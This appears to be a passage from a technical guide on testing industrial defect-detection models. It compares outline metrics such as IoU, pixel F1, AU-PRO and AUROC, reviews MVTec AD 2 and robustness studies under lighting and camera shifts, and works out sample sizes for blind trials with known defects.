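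If a model always draws scratches 0.10 mm too short, the right remedy is to add 0.10 mm to every measurement instead of using a guard band, because this corrects the error without rejecting any more good parts. To find out whether a model's error is consistent, a manufacturer has to compare the model's measurements with microscope measurements of the same scratches. The guard band also doesn't catch the broken scratch, because both 0.35 mm pieces are still under the lowered limit.

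### IoU and pixel F1

Researchers usually test a model's outlines by comparing them with outlines that people have drawn. The simplest measure is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels inside both outlines divided by the number inside at least one. It ranges from 0, when the outlines do not overlap, to 1, when they are identical. Suppose a defect covers 100 pixels and the model marks 90, of which 70 are in the defect. Together the outlines cover 100 + 90 − 70 = 120 pixels, so the IoU is 70/120, or about 0.58.

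Pixel F1, also called segmentation F1, applies the F1 formula to pixels instead of parts. In this example, 70 of the 90 marked pixels are correct (a precision of 0.78) and the model found 70 of the 100 defect pixels (a recall of 0.70), which gives an F1 of 0.74. For the same pair of outlines, F1 always equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). An outline with an F1 of 0.74 is therefore as good as one with an IoU of 0.58, so one paper's F1 is not directly comparable with another's IoU.

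Neither measure shows whether the station would make the right decision. The table applies IoU to the 0.55 mm scratch, assuming it is one pixel wide.

| Model's outline | IoU | Measured length | Station's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel short at each end | 0.82 | 0.45 mm | Accept (wrong) |
| Correct length, but one pixel too wide on each side | 0.33 | 0.55 mm | Reject (correct) |
| Correct shape, but one pixel to the side | 0 | 0.55 mm | Reject (correct) |

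The outline with the highest IoU is the only one that causes an escape. IoU weights all misplaced pixels equally, but when the limit is on length, only the pixels at the ends of the scratch affect the result.

Pixel F1 can also be high when a model misses most defects. Researchers normally count pixels over a whole test set instead of averaging over images, according to *From Benchmarks to Reality* (Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025). Suppose a test set has one large defect of 100,000 pixels and 100 scratches of 280 pixels each. A model that outlines the large defect perfectly and marks nothing else finds 78% of the defect pixels, so its pixel F1 is 88%, although it misses 100 of the 101 defects.

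### AU-PRO

AU-PRO, the area under the per-region overlap curve, gives every defect the same weight regardless of its size. At a given pixel threshold, researchers calculate the share of each defect's pixels that the model marks and average these shares over all the defects. They also calculate the false positive rate, which is the share of good pixels that the model marks by mistake. They repeat this at many thresholds and plot the average share against the false positive rate. AU-PRO is the area under this curve up to a chosen false positive rate, scaled so that a perfect result is 100%. The model that missed 100 of 101 defects would have an AU-PRO of about 1% if it left the scratches unmarked throughout that range.

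AU-PRO is usually calculated with a 30% upper limit on the share of defect-free pixels wrongly marked as defective. According to Liang and Osorio Rivera, the newer dataset MVTec AD 2 uses 5% instead, on the grounds that 30% tolerates too many false pixels for industrial inspection. They applied both limits to the same score maps from the detector INP-Former and got an AU-PRO of 54.9% with the looser limit and 26.7% with the stricter one. Two AU-PRO figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same limit. Even 5% is loose by factory standards, since it allows 250,000 false pixels in an image of 5 million.

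### Why pixel AUROC flatters

Many papers instead report pixel AUROC, the chance that a random defect pixel scores higher than a random good one. *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* shows a metal nut from MVTec AD on which PatchCore had a pixel AUROC of 0.989 but an IoU of only 0.673. Nearly a third of the pixels inside the predicted or true outline were inside only one of them.

AUROC is so high because most of the image is easy to classify. In MVTec AD, defects cover 0.08% to 3.87% of the image area across the 15 categories, and less than 1% in nine of them, according to *State-Message Interaction Adapter for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Segmentation* (2026). Almost every comparison used to calculate AUROC is therefore between a defect pixel and ordinary background far from the defect.

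Suppose a million-pixel image contains a 10,000-pixel defect, and a model gives the same distribution of scores to the defect and to a ring of 10,000 good pixels around it, with lower scores everywhere else. A defect pixel outscores all 980,000 good pixels outside the ring and, on average, half of the 10,000 in it, so the pixel AUROC is about 99.5%. But the best IoU the model can reach is 0.5, because no score threshold separates the defect from the ring.

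AU-PRO can also overstate how accurately a model outlines defects, because it only lightly penalises a halo of wrongly flagged pixels around a defect. *What Remains Normal?* (2026) reports a detector with a pixel AUROC of 98.7% and an AU-PRO of 97.7% on the capsules in MVTec AD, but a pixel F1 of 58.5%. The F1 is much more useful than the other two figures to a manufacturer who needs to measure defects.

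### MVTec AD 2

AU-PRO scores on older benchmarks were close to the maximum, so Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025) introduced a harder test in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset*, which appeared in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in 2026. The test has more than 8,000 high-resolution images in eight scenarios: cans, fabric, fruit jelly, rice, sheet metal, vials, wall plugs and walnuts. The scenarios include transparent and overlapping objects, defect-free items that vary a lot, and extremely small defects. Every detector in the original study averaged an AU-PRO below 60%.

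Li and colleagues report that more than a fifth of the defects cover fewer than 281 pixels and that the smallest covers five. The images measure up to 2,448 by 2,048 pixels. Shrinking an image of that size to 256 by 256 leaves a 281-pixel defect with fewer than four pixels. On hidden test images, PatchCore's AU-PRO with the 5% limit rose from 28.8% at 256 by 256 pixels to 41.9% at 512 by 512, according to figures that Liang and Osorio Rivera collected.

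The training images show only items without defects. MVTec keeps the correct outlines for the official test images private and scores submissions on its own server, so researchers cannot tune a model directly against the answers. In the 2025 Visual Anomaly and Novelty Detection (VAND) workshop challenge, each account could make only two submissions a week. Entrants also had to choose a pixel threshold, because the organisers ranked them by pixel F1.

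Existing detectors did badly on this measure, with average pixel F1 scores from 3.7% for PatchCore to 21.8% for MSFlow, according to Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues. PatchCore's AU-PRO was close to EfficientAD's at the same image size, but EfficientAD's pixel F1 was higher, at 15.4%. One likely reason is that AU-PRO covers many thresholds, while F1 depends on a single threshold that may have been badly set for PatchCore.

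The 2025 winner, ISVL, reached 53.8%, and RoBiS came second with 51.0%. RoBiS cuts each image into overlapping squares so that small defects keep their detail, and runs INP-Former on each square. It then redraws the suspected defects using Segment Anything, a general-purpose network for outlining objects. Redrawing raised pixel F1 on the public test images from 34.4% to 46.9%. Li and colleagues attribute most of the gain to filling in the interiors of fabric defects, and say redrawing had little effect on scores for small or thin defects. A manufacturer looking for fine scratches would therefore benefit much less than the average gain.

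The VAND 4.0 Challenge reused the dataset in 2026, this time requiring the same method and settings for all eight objects. SuperADD averaged 57.4%, and 54.4% on images that mix familiar and unfamiliar lighting. These appear to be the highest published averages, although an unpublished entry could have scored higher. SuperADD builds on PatchCore but uses a much larger pretrained network, and it sets its pixel threshold using only defect-free images.

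Results differ greatly between objects, which the averages do not show. The table gives results on the hidden test images taken under the same lighting as the training images. Class F1 measures how well RoBiS sorted whole images into good and defective, and AU-PRO uses the 5% limit.

| Object | RoBiS, class F1 | RoBiS, AU-PRO | RoBiS, pixel F1 | SuperADD, pixel F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cans | 60.9% | 30.3% | 1.9% | 11.6% |
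| Fabric | 83.8% | 79.5% | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| Fruit jelly | 87.4% | 74.5% | 53.6% | 68.0% |
| Rice | 72.0% | 62.3% | 63.9% | 73.8% |
| Sheet metal | 87.7% | 75.5% | 71.0% | 55.7% |
| Vials | 84.6% | 76.8% | 48.7% | 64.4% |
| Wall plugs | 75.2% | 62.2% | 14.4% | 26.4% |
| Walnuts | 85.4% | 77.1% | 67.1% | 70.9% |

SuperADD outlined defects more accurately on average, but RoBiS was much more accurate on sheet metal. Roming and colleagues report that SuperADD often fails to identify very thin scratches on cans and sheet metal, single hairs in fruit jelly, and missing parts, such as when a vial is empty.

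Results on a small public sample can also be misleading. SuperADD's pixel F1 for wall plugs was 79.2% on the public test images but 26.4% on the hidden ones. Roming and colleagues attribute the gap to subtler defects in the hidden set. A factory that tests a model on its most obvious defects could overestimate the model's performance in production just as badly.

### Good verdicts with poor outlines

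On cans, RoBiS had a class F1 of 60.9% for sorting good items from defective ones, but a pixel F1 of only 1.9% for outlining the defects. In the public test images of cans, 15 in every 27 are defective, so a model that rejected every can would have a class F1 of 71.4%. If the hidden images have a similar mix, RoBiS also sorted cans poorly.

The results for fabric and vials are better evidence that sorting accuracy and outlining accuracy can differ. RoBiS sorted the two products about equally well, but its pixel F1 was 87.5% for fabric and 48.7% for vials. Its AU-PRO scores for the two were also similar, which suggests that its score maps located most of the vial defects but its final outlines fitted them badly.

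A model can also reject a defective part for the wrong reason. If it flags a harmless reflection and misses the crack beside it, the verdict counts as correct, but the model may accept a cracked part that has no reflection. Comparing the model's outline with the defect's actual outline can reveal this problem.

The results of a 2026 competition on images of semiconductor wafers diverge even more. *ICME 2026 Grand Challenge on Cross-Scenario Defect Detection and Fine-Grained Severity Grading* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for 14 teams on outlining defects, identifying their types, and screening, which means separating defective images from good ones.

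| Team | Average IoU | Screening score |
|---|---|---|
| trios | 0.467 | 1.000 |
| KZRR_sdu | 0.628 | 1.000 |
| limzero | 0.772 | 0.255 |

The team with the most accurate outlines had the worst screening score, and one of the two teams with perfect screening had the second-lowest IoU. KZRR_sdu used a one-class detector to decide whether an image contained a defect, then a supervised model to locate and classify it. A factory could similarly use one model to find marks and another to measure them, and test each on its own task.

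The competition also asked teams to grade each defect as acceptable, marginally unacceptable, unacceptable or grossly unacceptable. Some teams calculated the grade partly from the outline's area and shape, but the winner trained its network to predict the grade directly. An entrant from Schneider Electric raised its own test score from 0.441 to 0.802 by replacing written rules with a trained grader. Errors in the outline may affect a trained grader less than a fixed limit, but a trained grader is harder to check against a written specification.

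Sun and colleagues scored the grades with a version of kappa that penalises an error by the square of its distance on the scale. Grading a marginally unacceptable defect as acceptable is an error of one step, so the score penalises it a ninth as much as grading a grossly unacceptable defect as acceptable, which is an error of three steps. Either error would let a defective part ship, so a manufacturer should count how many unacceptable defects a model grades as acceptable, even if its kappa is high.

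### Disagreement over a defect's edges

All these scores use the human outline as the correct answer. *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* points out that experts may agree that a defect exists, and where it is, but draw its boundary differently. For example, a stain that fades into the surrounding metal has no obvious edge.

Small differences between experts' outlines lower intersection over union (IoU) most when the defect is small. Suppose two experts outline the same square mark, and one draws each side one pixel further out than the other. If the smaller outline is 20 by 20 pixels, the larger is 22 by 22, and their IoU is 400/484, or 0.83. If the smaller outline is 5 by 5, their IoU is 25/49, or 0.51. A model that exactly reproduced one expert's outline of the small mark would score only 0.51 against the other's. A low IoU on tiny defects can therefore result from uncertain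 labels as well as from a poor model.

A manufacturer can estimate how much of the error comes from the labels by having several inspectors outline the same defects independently and calculating the IoU between their outlines. Once a model agrees with the inspectors as well as they agree with each other, a higher IoU against one person's outlines means little. The Los Alamos team also measures the distance between the centres of two outlines. In the example of the two squares, this distance is zero, which shows that the experts marked the same defect but not how large it is.

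The disagreement matters most when a measurement is close to a limit. With 0.05 mm pixels, the two experts' measurements of the mark differ by 0.10 mm, which is more than the 0.08 mm guard band. A better model cannot resolve this, so the specification has to either define where a mark ends, for example by setting how much darker a pixel must be than its surroundings, or name a measuring instrument whose reading is final.

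How inspectors draw the reference outlines can also bias a test. In the Los Alamos software, Segment Anything proposes a boundary, which an inspector can accept, reject or adjust. This probably saves time, but an inspector may accept a boundary that is slightly wrong. A model that makes the same error will then seem more accurate than it is, so people who have not seen the proposed boundaries should draw at least some of the test outlines.

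### When outlines do not matter

If the specification permits no defect of any size, the station only has to accept or reject each part. A crack in a safety-critical part or a missing wire means rejection, however accurately the model outlines the defect. For such defects, a manufacturer should judge the model by its miss rate and false reject rate, and should not rule it out because of a low IoU. Even a rough outline shows a reviewing inspector where to look and helps engineers trace the defect to its cause.

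Outlines affect the verdict when the rules depend on a mark's size, number or position. The rules at the Bosch station allow some marks on the lower seat that they forbid on the sealing line, so an outline a few pixels out of place could change the verdict. The most useful test for rules like these uses parts with marks close to the permitted limits and counts how many the station wrongly accepts or rejects.

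## Tests under changed lighting, cameras and products

In most of the benchmark results so far, the test images were taken under the same lamp, with the same camera and of the same kind of product as the training images. On a production line, lamps dim, technicians replace cameras and suppliers change their materials. A model that met its error limits in testing can exceed them after any of these changes, often with no obvious sign of a problem.

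### Kinds of shift

Imaging shifts, such as a dimmer lamp, a dirty lens or a bumped camera, change the image of a part without changing the part. They can change the scores of both good and defective parts.

Product shifts change the good parts themselves. A new supplier's metal may be shinier, a new batch of plastic may have a slightly different colour, and a worn tool may leave a rougher edge. The model should accept the parts that still meet the specification and reject the rest, but a one-class detector measures only how unusual a part looks.

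A new type of defect may score lower than the defects in the validation test. Good parts still score as before, so the false reject rate stays the same even though the miss rate has risen.

A change in the incoming defect rate changes how many defects reach customers, even if both of the model's error rates stay the same. If the incoming rate rises from 1% to 3%, shipments inspected by the hypothetical Model A, which misses 2% of defects, contain 624 defective parts per million instead of 204.

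One event can cause several shifts at once. A new supplier's castings might reflect more light, crack more often and contain a kind of inclusion that the old castings never had.

Most published experiments test imaging shifts, which researchers can create with software or by moving a lamp. There is less evidence on ordinary changes in production. One example is Pfab and Rothering's solder-joint test, in which two models met their limit on missed defects at first but not on later data from the same line.

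### Moved scores and lost separation

A change in lighting, cameras or products can raise the error rates by moving all the scores while the threshold stays fixed, or by moving the scores of good and defective parts closer together.

Suppose the scores of good parts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and those of defective parts follow N(4,1). The station rejects parts that score above 2. The table shows what happens if every score falls by 1, if every score rises by 1, and if the defective parts' mean falls to 2 while the good parts' scores stay the same.

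| Condition | Good parts | Defective parts | False reject rate | Miss rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | N(0,1) | N(4,1) | 2.3% | 2.3% | 99.8% |
| All scores fall by 1 | N(−1,1) | N(3,1) | 0.1% | 15.9% | 99.8% |
| All scores rise by 1 | N(1,1) | N(5,1) | 15.9% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| Separation halves | N(0,1) | N(2,1) | 2.3% | 50% | 92.1% |

When every score falls by 1, the miss rate rises sevenfold, but the AUROC within the new condition stays the same because defective parts still rank the same against good ones. Even if half the test images came from the old condition and half from the new, the AUROC would still be 99.5%.

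With an incoming defect rate of 1%, this failure lowers the station's reject rate from 3.2% to 1.0% but raises the shipped defect rate from 235 to 1,602 ppm. Managers could easily mistake the lower reject rate for an improvement in the process.

Moving the threshold from 2 to 1 would bring both error rates back to 2.3%. When the separation halves, no threshold can restore those rates. The best balance is a threshold of 1, at which the station misses 15.9% of defective parts and rejects 15.9% of good ones.

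### The Valeo and Intel drift test

Baitieva and colleagues trained their eight one-class detectors on normal images and then altered the test images with software. They used VAD, BTAD and their selection from Real-IAD. Each test image received one or two random changes from three groups:

- camera quality: blur or noise
- lighting: shadows, or brightness, contrast and saturation between 0.5 and 1.5 times the original
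- camera position: a rotation of up to 5 degrees, a crop that kept 80% to 100% of the image, or a change of perspective

They also tested the detectors on AeBAD, a dataset of aircraft-engine blades for which photographers physically changed the background, lighting and camera angle. Each cell in the table below gives the result without the changes, then with them. PG2 is the share of good parts accepted at a 2% miss rate.

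| Model | AUROC, software changes | PG2, software changes | AUROC, AeBAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 91.6% → 74.4% | 40.9% → 14.2% | 71.9% → 70.3% |
| MMR | 91.2% → 65.2% | 44.4% → 17.3% | 84.8% → 81.8% |
| CSFlow | 87.9% → 59.4% | 37.1% → 3.6% | 63.7% → 56.3% |
| SimpleNet | 80.7% → 56.5% | 31.4% → 3.4% | 60.4% → 52.1% |
| GLASS | 86.3% → 55.9% | 28.8% → 5.8% | 72.7% → 55.6% |
| MSFlow | 87.9% → 53.6% | 38.4% → 5.2% | 62.2% → 50.7% |
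| DRAEM | 77.6% → 52.4% | 28.2% → 3.4% | 59.6% → 54.8% |
| RD4AD | 90.7% → 48.6% | 44.7% → 2.0% | 80.7% → 77.0% |

RD4AD was almost as good as PatchCore on the original images but no better than chance on the altered ones. The researchers suspect the cause is the first layer of its pretrained network, which PatchCore does not use. PatchCore's average AUROC held up best, but the drop in its performance varied widely between datasets. Its PG2 fell from 16.5% to 13.0% on VAD and from 39.0% to 0.7% on the Real-IAD selection.

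These software changes are severe for a controlled station. In an image 2,000 pixels wide, a rotation of 5 degrees moves the middle of each side edge by about 87 pixels, or 4.4 mm if each pixel covers 0.05 mm. A rigid fixture should hold parts far more precisely than that, and brightness should not halve from one part to the next unless a lamp is failing. The test is best treated as a check on what happens when equipment breaks or someone sets up the station wrongly. A plant can record image brightness and part position for a few months to see how much of this range applies to its line.

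The losses on AeBAD were smaller, at 1.6 to 17.1 points, but several detectors already performed poorly on these blades before conditions changed. MSFlow fell 11.5 points from 62.2%, almost to the 50% that random scores would give. PatchCore lost very little, but its score was only 71.9% to begin with.

PG2 resets the threshold to suit the altered images, so the test does not show how well a factory's existing threshold would have worked on them. The AUROC figures also do not show how much of the loss came from shifted scores rather than poorer separation between normal and defective items.

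### The 2026 capture-shift study

In *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, Efe and Temizel (2026) measured the two causes separately. They tested detectors on the logical defects in MVTec LOCO, such as missing or wrongly combined parts. They randomly left each test image unaltered, darkened it by 20%, 40% or 60%, or shrank it by 5%, 10% or 15%. They repeated the random assignment 100 times and averaged the results.

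The study first calculated AUROC within each altered condition, where any loss must come from worse separation between defective and normal images. It then calculated AUROC across all the images combined. The additional loss arose because scores from different conditions were no longer comparable.

| Model | Unaltered | Within altered conditions | Mixed | Lost separation | Moved scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
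| CSAD | 97.7% | 75.0% | 68.1% | 22.7 points | 6.9 points |
| SALAD | 96.4% | 85.6% | 62.3% | 10.8 points | 23.3 points |
| LogSAD | 89.2% | 77.5% | 73.9% | 11.7 points | 3.6 points |
| PatchCore | 75.4% | 68.3% | 65.7% | 7.1 points | 2.6 points |
| Efe and Temizel's classifier | 93.2% | 92.8% | 92.5% | 0.4 points | 0.3 points |

The four existing detectors lost 9.7 to 34.1 points in total, and the two best on unaltered images lost the most. A separate threshold for each lighting condition and camera distance would help SALAD considerably but could not restore CSAD, which had lost most of its ability to separate defective from normal products. A single threshold may be unsafe even when shifted scores cause only a small loss. In the earlier example, an equal mix of old and new images lowered AUROC by only 0.3 points, although the miss rate in the new condition was seven times as high.

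Efe and Temizel trained their own classifier on good images and on versions of them with artificial defects added by an image editor. It lost only 0.7 points, although its training included no changes of brightness or size. This may be because it compares evidence for a good part with evidence for a defect, whereas the other detectors partly measure distance from the training images, which any change in appearance can increase. On unaltered images, it scored 3.2 points below SALAD and 4.5 below CSAD, so one of those might work better at a station that keeps its imaging constant.

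These changes are also large for a fixed camera. A camera 500 mm from the part would have to move back about 26 mm to shrink the image by 5%. A 20% loss of light is more plausible, since lamps dim with age. But darkening an image with software does not add the noise or uneven shading of a photograph taken in poor light, so the study may understate the effect of a failing lamp.

### MVTec AD 2 by lighting

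MVTec AD 2 avoids that limitation because its photographers changed the actual lighting. Each object appears in regular light, underexposed, overexposed and under at least one additional light source. Liang and Osorio Rivera split INP-Former's results on the public test images by lighting condition. INP-Former summarises the normal content of each image in a few "prototypes", and they tested both the default of six and a version with one. The table shows the change from regular lighting in percentage points, using the 5% limit for AU-PRO.

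| Lighting | Objects | AUROC, six prototypes | AUROC, one | AU-PRO, six | AU-PRO, one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underexposed | 8 | −4.0 | −2.6 | −4.7 | −3.1 |
| Overexposed | 8 | +1.1 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| Additional light 1 | 8 | −1.7 | −5.1 | −9.3 | −4.3 |
| Additional light 2 | 7 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −3.4 | +0.5 |
| Additional light 3 | 7 | −2.5 | −6.7 | −5.9 | −1.4 |

Underexposure lowered both AUROC and AU-PRO with either one prototype or six, while overexposure had little effect. The additional lights usually reduced AUROC more with one prototype and AU-PRO more with six, so the better setting depends on whether the factory needs to decide if a part is defective or to outline the defect.

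Small differences in this table mean little because each object has only 4 to 12 good images per condition, alongside 15 defective ones. Fruit jelly has five good images, so a single unusual one can change its AUROC by up to 20 points. The model was also weak in regular light, where it averaged 68.2% with six prototypes. Because each AUROC figure compares images within one condition, it doesn't show whether scores shift between conditions.

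The benchmark includes a hidden test set with mixed lighting. At 512 by 512 pixels, PatchCore had an AU-PRO score of 41.9% in regular light and EfficientAD had 40.0%. With mixed lighting, PatchCore fell to 35.8% and EfficientAD to 25.3%. A factory that compared the two only in regular light would have had little reason to prefer either. *SuperAD* (2025) reports a drop of 51.1% for MSFlow.

### Restoring the imaging

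If a change in the lamp or camera shifted the scores, undoing that change moves them back and corrects both kinds of failure. It is also the only remedy when the defect no longer appears in the image.

Suppose a scratch has a brightness of 240 on a background of 250, and the camera records nothing above 255. If the light becomes 20% stronger, the camera records 255 for both and the scratch disappears. Darkening the picture afterwards cannot bring it back. If the light becomes 40% weaker instead, the values are 144 and 150, and a model could still tell them apart. For this reason, Efe and Temizel tested darkening but not brightening.

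Restoring the imaging does nothing about a new supplier's metal or a new type of defect.

### Resetting the threshold

Resetting the threshold corrects only the errors caused by a shift in scores. The usual method is to choose the threshold that gives the same false reject rate as before on a new set of good parts. In the example where every score fell by 1, this lowers the threshold from 2 to 1 and restores both error rates.

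The same procedure can also appear to succeed when it has failed. If the separation in the example halves, good parts still score N(0,1), so the procedure leaves the threshold at 2 and confirms a false reject rate of 2.3%, but the station now misses half of all defective parts. Detecting this requires images of known defective parts taken under the new conditions.

Setting the threshold from recent production instead of verified good parts is even riskier. If the software always rejects the highest-scoring 1% of parts and the incoming defect rate rises to 5%, at least four out of five defective parts will pass, however good the model is.

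### Adapting from a few good images

A one-class detector compares each part with a reference built from training images of good parts. When the lighting changes, that reference is out of date, so the scores may separate good and defective parts badly even though the defects are still visible. New images of good parts, taken under the changed lighting, can restore separation that adjusting the threshold cannot.

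In *Renormaly*, Cao, Nghiem and colleagues (2026) tested how often this is the problem. They built simple detectors on four pretrained networks. Like PatchCore, these detectors compare images with stored features. The test images came from RobustAD, a dataset of metal parts, circuit boards and piled bags photographed under real changes of conditions. Wherever a detector lost at least five points of AUROC, they rebuilt its stored features from 16 good images taken under the new condition and left the network unchanged.

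The average loss ranged from 19.9 to 45.2 points, depending on the network, and the new images recovered a median of 93% to 99% of it. The original reference also received 16 extra images, so the gain did not come just from having more data. So in these tests, the networks' features still distinguished defects from good parts in most cases.

Renormaly's own method, which has the same name, needs fewer new images. It first alters the brightness, contrast and background of the original training images to learn how such changes affect the features. At inspection, it reduces any such effect that extends across most of the image, on the assumption that a defect covers only a small area. If the factory supplies a few good images from the new condition, the method also shifts the features so that those images match the old reference, but shifts them less when the difference could be due to chance.

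Han, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, take a different approach. They use up to eight verified good images and, at each position in the image, find the directions in which the features of those images differ from one another. They treat these differences as harmless and remove them from the training and test features:

corrected feature = f − VVᵀ(f − μ)

Here f is the original feature vector, μ is the average feature vector of the new good images at that position, and the columns of V are the directions to remove. Eight images can differ in at most seven directions, so most of each vector stays unchanged.

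| Detector and method | Dataset | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore with SPARC, 8 images | MVTec AD 2 | 68.7% | 83.6% |
| PatchCore with SPARC, 8 images | AeBAD | 64.1% | 66.3% |
| PatchCore with 4 new images | RobustAD | 70.8% | 84.8% |
| PatchCore with 4 new images | AeBAD | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Renormaly, no new images and then 4 | RobustAD | 85.4% | 91.3% |
| Renormaly, no new images and then 4 | AeBAD | 87.6% | 91.7% |

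New images did little to improve PatchCore's performance on AeBAD in either study. This fits the Valeo and Intel result, in which the shift lowered its performance on that dataset by only 1.6 points, so updating the reference could recover little.

SPARC may help less in a factory than it did on MVTec AD 2. The benchmark includes photos of the same scene under several lights, so some of the eight images could show the same objects as the test images. When Han and colleagues excluded those scenes, the gains were smaller but still positive for most of the affected detectors. On two datasets without deliberate shifts, SPARC made little difference on average and made some detectors worse. This is a reason not to leave such a correction running when nothing has changed.

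Both methods can also remove evidence of real defects. Renormaly assumes that defects are local, which could fail for a wrong coating or a dull finish because these change the whole surface, much as a different lamp would. SPARC can remove evidence of a defect if one of the "good" images contains a similar one. Suppose the features at one position are (2, 0) in a clean image and (2, 3) in one with an unnoticed scratch. The average is (2, 1.5), and SPARC removes all variation in the second number. A clean part with features (2, 0) and a badly scratched part with features (2, 6) then both become (2, 1.5).

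Han and colleagues tested this risk by replacing some of the eight good images with defective ones. On average, SPARC still improved AUROC with three defective images among the eight, but its ability to locate defects declined sooner.

### Gradual drift and continual training

Changes on a line can also build up slowly. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge*, a benchmark by Weatherly and Lin (2026), simulates this with photographs of magnetic tiles. They altered the colours in the photographs in ten increasingly severe steps, then did the same with blur and with geometric distortion such as rotation and shear. At each step, they trained the models on images of defect-free tiles altered to that degree. After the last step, they tested the models on images from all ten steps.

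They set each threshold at the 97.5th percentile of the training scores, so the results include miss rates as well as AUROC.

| Model | Colour: AUROC, miss rate | Blur: AUROC, miss rate | Geometry: AUROC, miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOSaur | 92.8%, 13.9% | 89.1%, 32.4% | 51.9%, 95.0% |
| PatchCore with replay | 83.6%, 47.0% | 83.2%, 31.5% | 50.9%, 95.8% |
| UCAD | 56.6%, 85.9% | 58.2%, 86.3% | 48.0%, 89.3% |

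DINOSaur, Weatherly and Lin's own method, stores a separate memory bank for each step and compares a new part with the bank whose images look most similar overall. "Replay" means that PatchCore kept 100 images from each earlier step. Of three methods designed for continual training, UCAD performed best on MVTec AD, but PatchCore with replay clearly beat it on colour and blur.

PatchCore had almost the same AUROC for colour and blur but missed 47.0% of defects in one case and 31.5% in the other. This is another reason to measure errors at the threshold in use. Even DINOSaur, which received new defect-free images at every step, missed about one defective tile in seven under colour drift.

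Under geometric distortion, every method performed close to chance, perhaps partly because of how the images were made. Rotating or shrinking a picture leaves empty areas that software has to fill. Weatherly and Lin left out the pixel-level results because this padding dominated them, and the padding could have affected the whole-image scores too. The near-chance scores are a good reason to keep cameras and fixtures rigid, but they do not show that a tilt of a degree or two would make a detector fail.

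Retraining a model on a new product or condition can also make it worse at the old ones, which matters if a line switches back to an earlier product. *InCLAD* (Marcjan, Wilk-Kołodziejczyk and Corizzo, 2026) measured this forgetting in nine detectors that learned one product after another. The products changed abruptly, so the results don't cover gradual drift. Without safeguards, learning later products lowered AUROC on earlier ones by an average of 8.8 points. Replay or separate memories for each product reduced the loss to 2.7 points and raised average AUROC from 58.8% to 73.7%. A factory with enough storage can avoid the problem by keeping a separate model for each product and loading the right one.

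### How adaptation can hide a growing defect

Suppose a specification permits burrs of up to 0.10 mm on a cut edge, and tool wear makes the burrs on new parts 0.02 mm longer each week. The detector rejects a part if its burr is more than 0.05 mm longer than the burrs in its reference images. With the original reference images, which show no burrs, it starts rejecting parts in week 3, when the burrs reach 0.06 mm.

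Those parts still meet the specification, so the engineers may reasonably update the reference. If they replace it every week with parts the detector has just accepted, each week's parts differ from the reference by only 0.02 mm, and the detector accepts them all. By week 6, the burrs measure 0.12 mm and every part the factory ships is defective.

The methods for adapting from a few images differ in how they would handle this. Renormaly is designed to remove consistent differences between the old and new reference images, which would include a burr on every new image. SPARC leaves in place a difference that all the images share, but it would remove a burr that appears on only some of them. Its test with defective images did not include a single defect that grows in one place. Marcjan and colleagues warn more generally that errors can accumulate in continually trained systems if nobody carefully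 monitors the changes in production.

Verified images prevent the problem only if someone compares the parts with the specification. An inspector who only checks that this week's parts look like last week's would accept the burr, just as the detector does. In the example, measuring the burrs on the proposed reference parts would stop the update in week 6. The factory can also keep the original reference and track the total drift of current parts from it. It can also refuse any update that makes the model accept a stored part with a 0.12 mm burr.

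## Trials with known defects and the sample sizes they need

An engineer can check one of a model's results with a stored part that has a known burr, but measuring the miss rate takes many such parts. In a trial with known defects, experimenters mix good parts with parts whose defects they have verified, run the batch through inspection without revealing which are which, and count the errors. *A Statistical Framework for Improved Automatic Flaw Detection in Nondestructive Evaluation Images* (Tian, Maitra and colleagues, 2017) calls planted flaws "targets" because the experimenters know where they are and the inspectors generally do not.

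The number of defective parts a trial needs depends mainly on how low a miss rate the factory wants to demonstrate. Demonstrating a very low rate takes thousands of defective parts.

### Running a blind trial

Das (2020), in *Evaluation of Visual Inspection in Parenteral Products*, describes a trial with 100 vials of injectable medicine, 20 defective and 80 good. Expert inspectors first verified the condition of every vial. Three other inspectors, who weren't told which vials were defective, then each judged all 100 on each of three days. They accepted a defective vial in 5 of 180 inspections (2.8%) and rejected a good one in 33 of 720 (4.6%).

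One good vial caused 8 of the 33 false rejects. Das recommends that experts re-examine it and preferably replace it with a more obviously good one. Replacing it makes the answers less disputable, but it also makes the next trial easier than production, where borderline vials still occur.

A trial is blind for a model only if the engineers have not used the trial parts, or other photographs of them, to train the model, choose between versions or set its threshold. For human inspectors, the parts must also carry no visible identifying marks. *Visual Inspection of Medicinal Products for Parenteral Use*, an ECA Foundation guide (Posset, Krumbein and colleagues, 2025), recommends putting invisible codes on test vials and checking the vials at least every six months, which would reveal good vials that handling has scratched.

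Half of the parts in a trial can be defective without affecting a fixed model's miss rate, because its output for one part does not depend on the parts before it. Human inspectors would miss a smaller share of the defects in such a trial than they do in production, because people are more likely to miss a defect when defects are rare (the low-prevalence effect).

### The zero-miss rule

Suppose an inspection has a true miss rate of m and the trial contains n defects, drawn independently from the kinds that occur in production. The inspection catches each defect with probability 1 − m, so it catches all of them with probability (1 − m)^n. At a miss rate of 10%, the chance of catching 29 out of 29 is 0.9^29, or 4.7%, and at any higher miss rate the chance is smaller. If a factory accepts an inspection only when it catches all 29 defects, an inspection with a miss rate above 10% has less than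 a 5% chance of being accepted, which is what 95% confidence means here.

Setting (1 − m)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives the number of defects needed, rounded up:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − m)

For small miss rates, this is roughly 3/m. The first column of results below uses this formula, and the other two show how many defects the trial needs if the inspection misses one or two of them.

| Miss rate to demonstrate, at most | Defects needed, no misses | One miss | Two misses |
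|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

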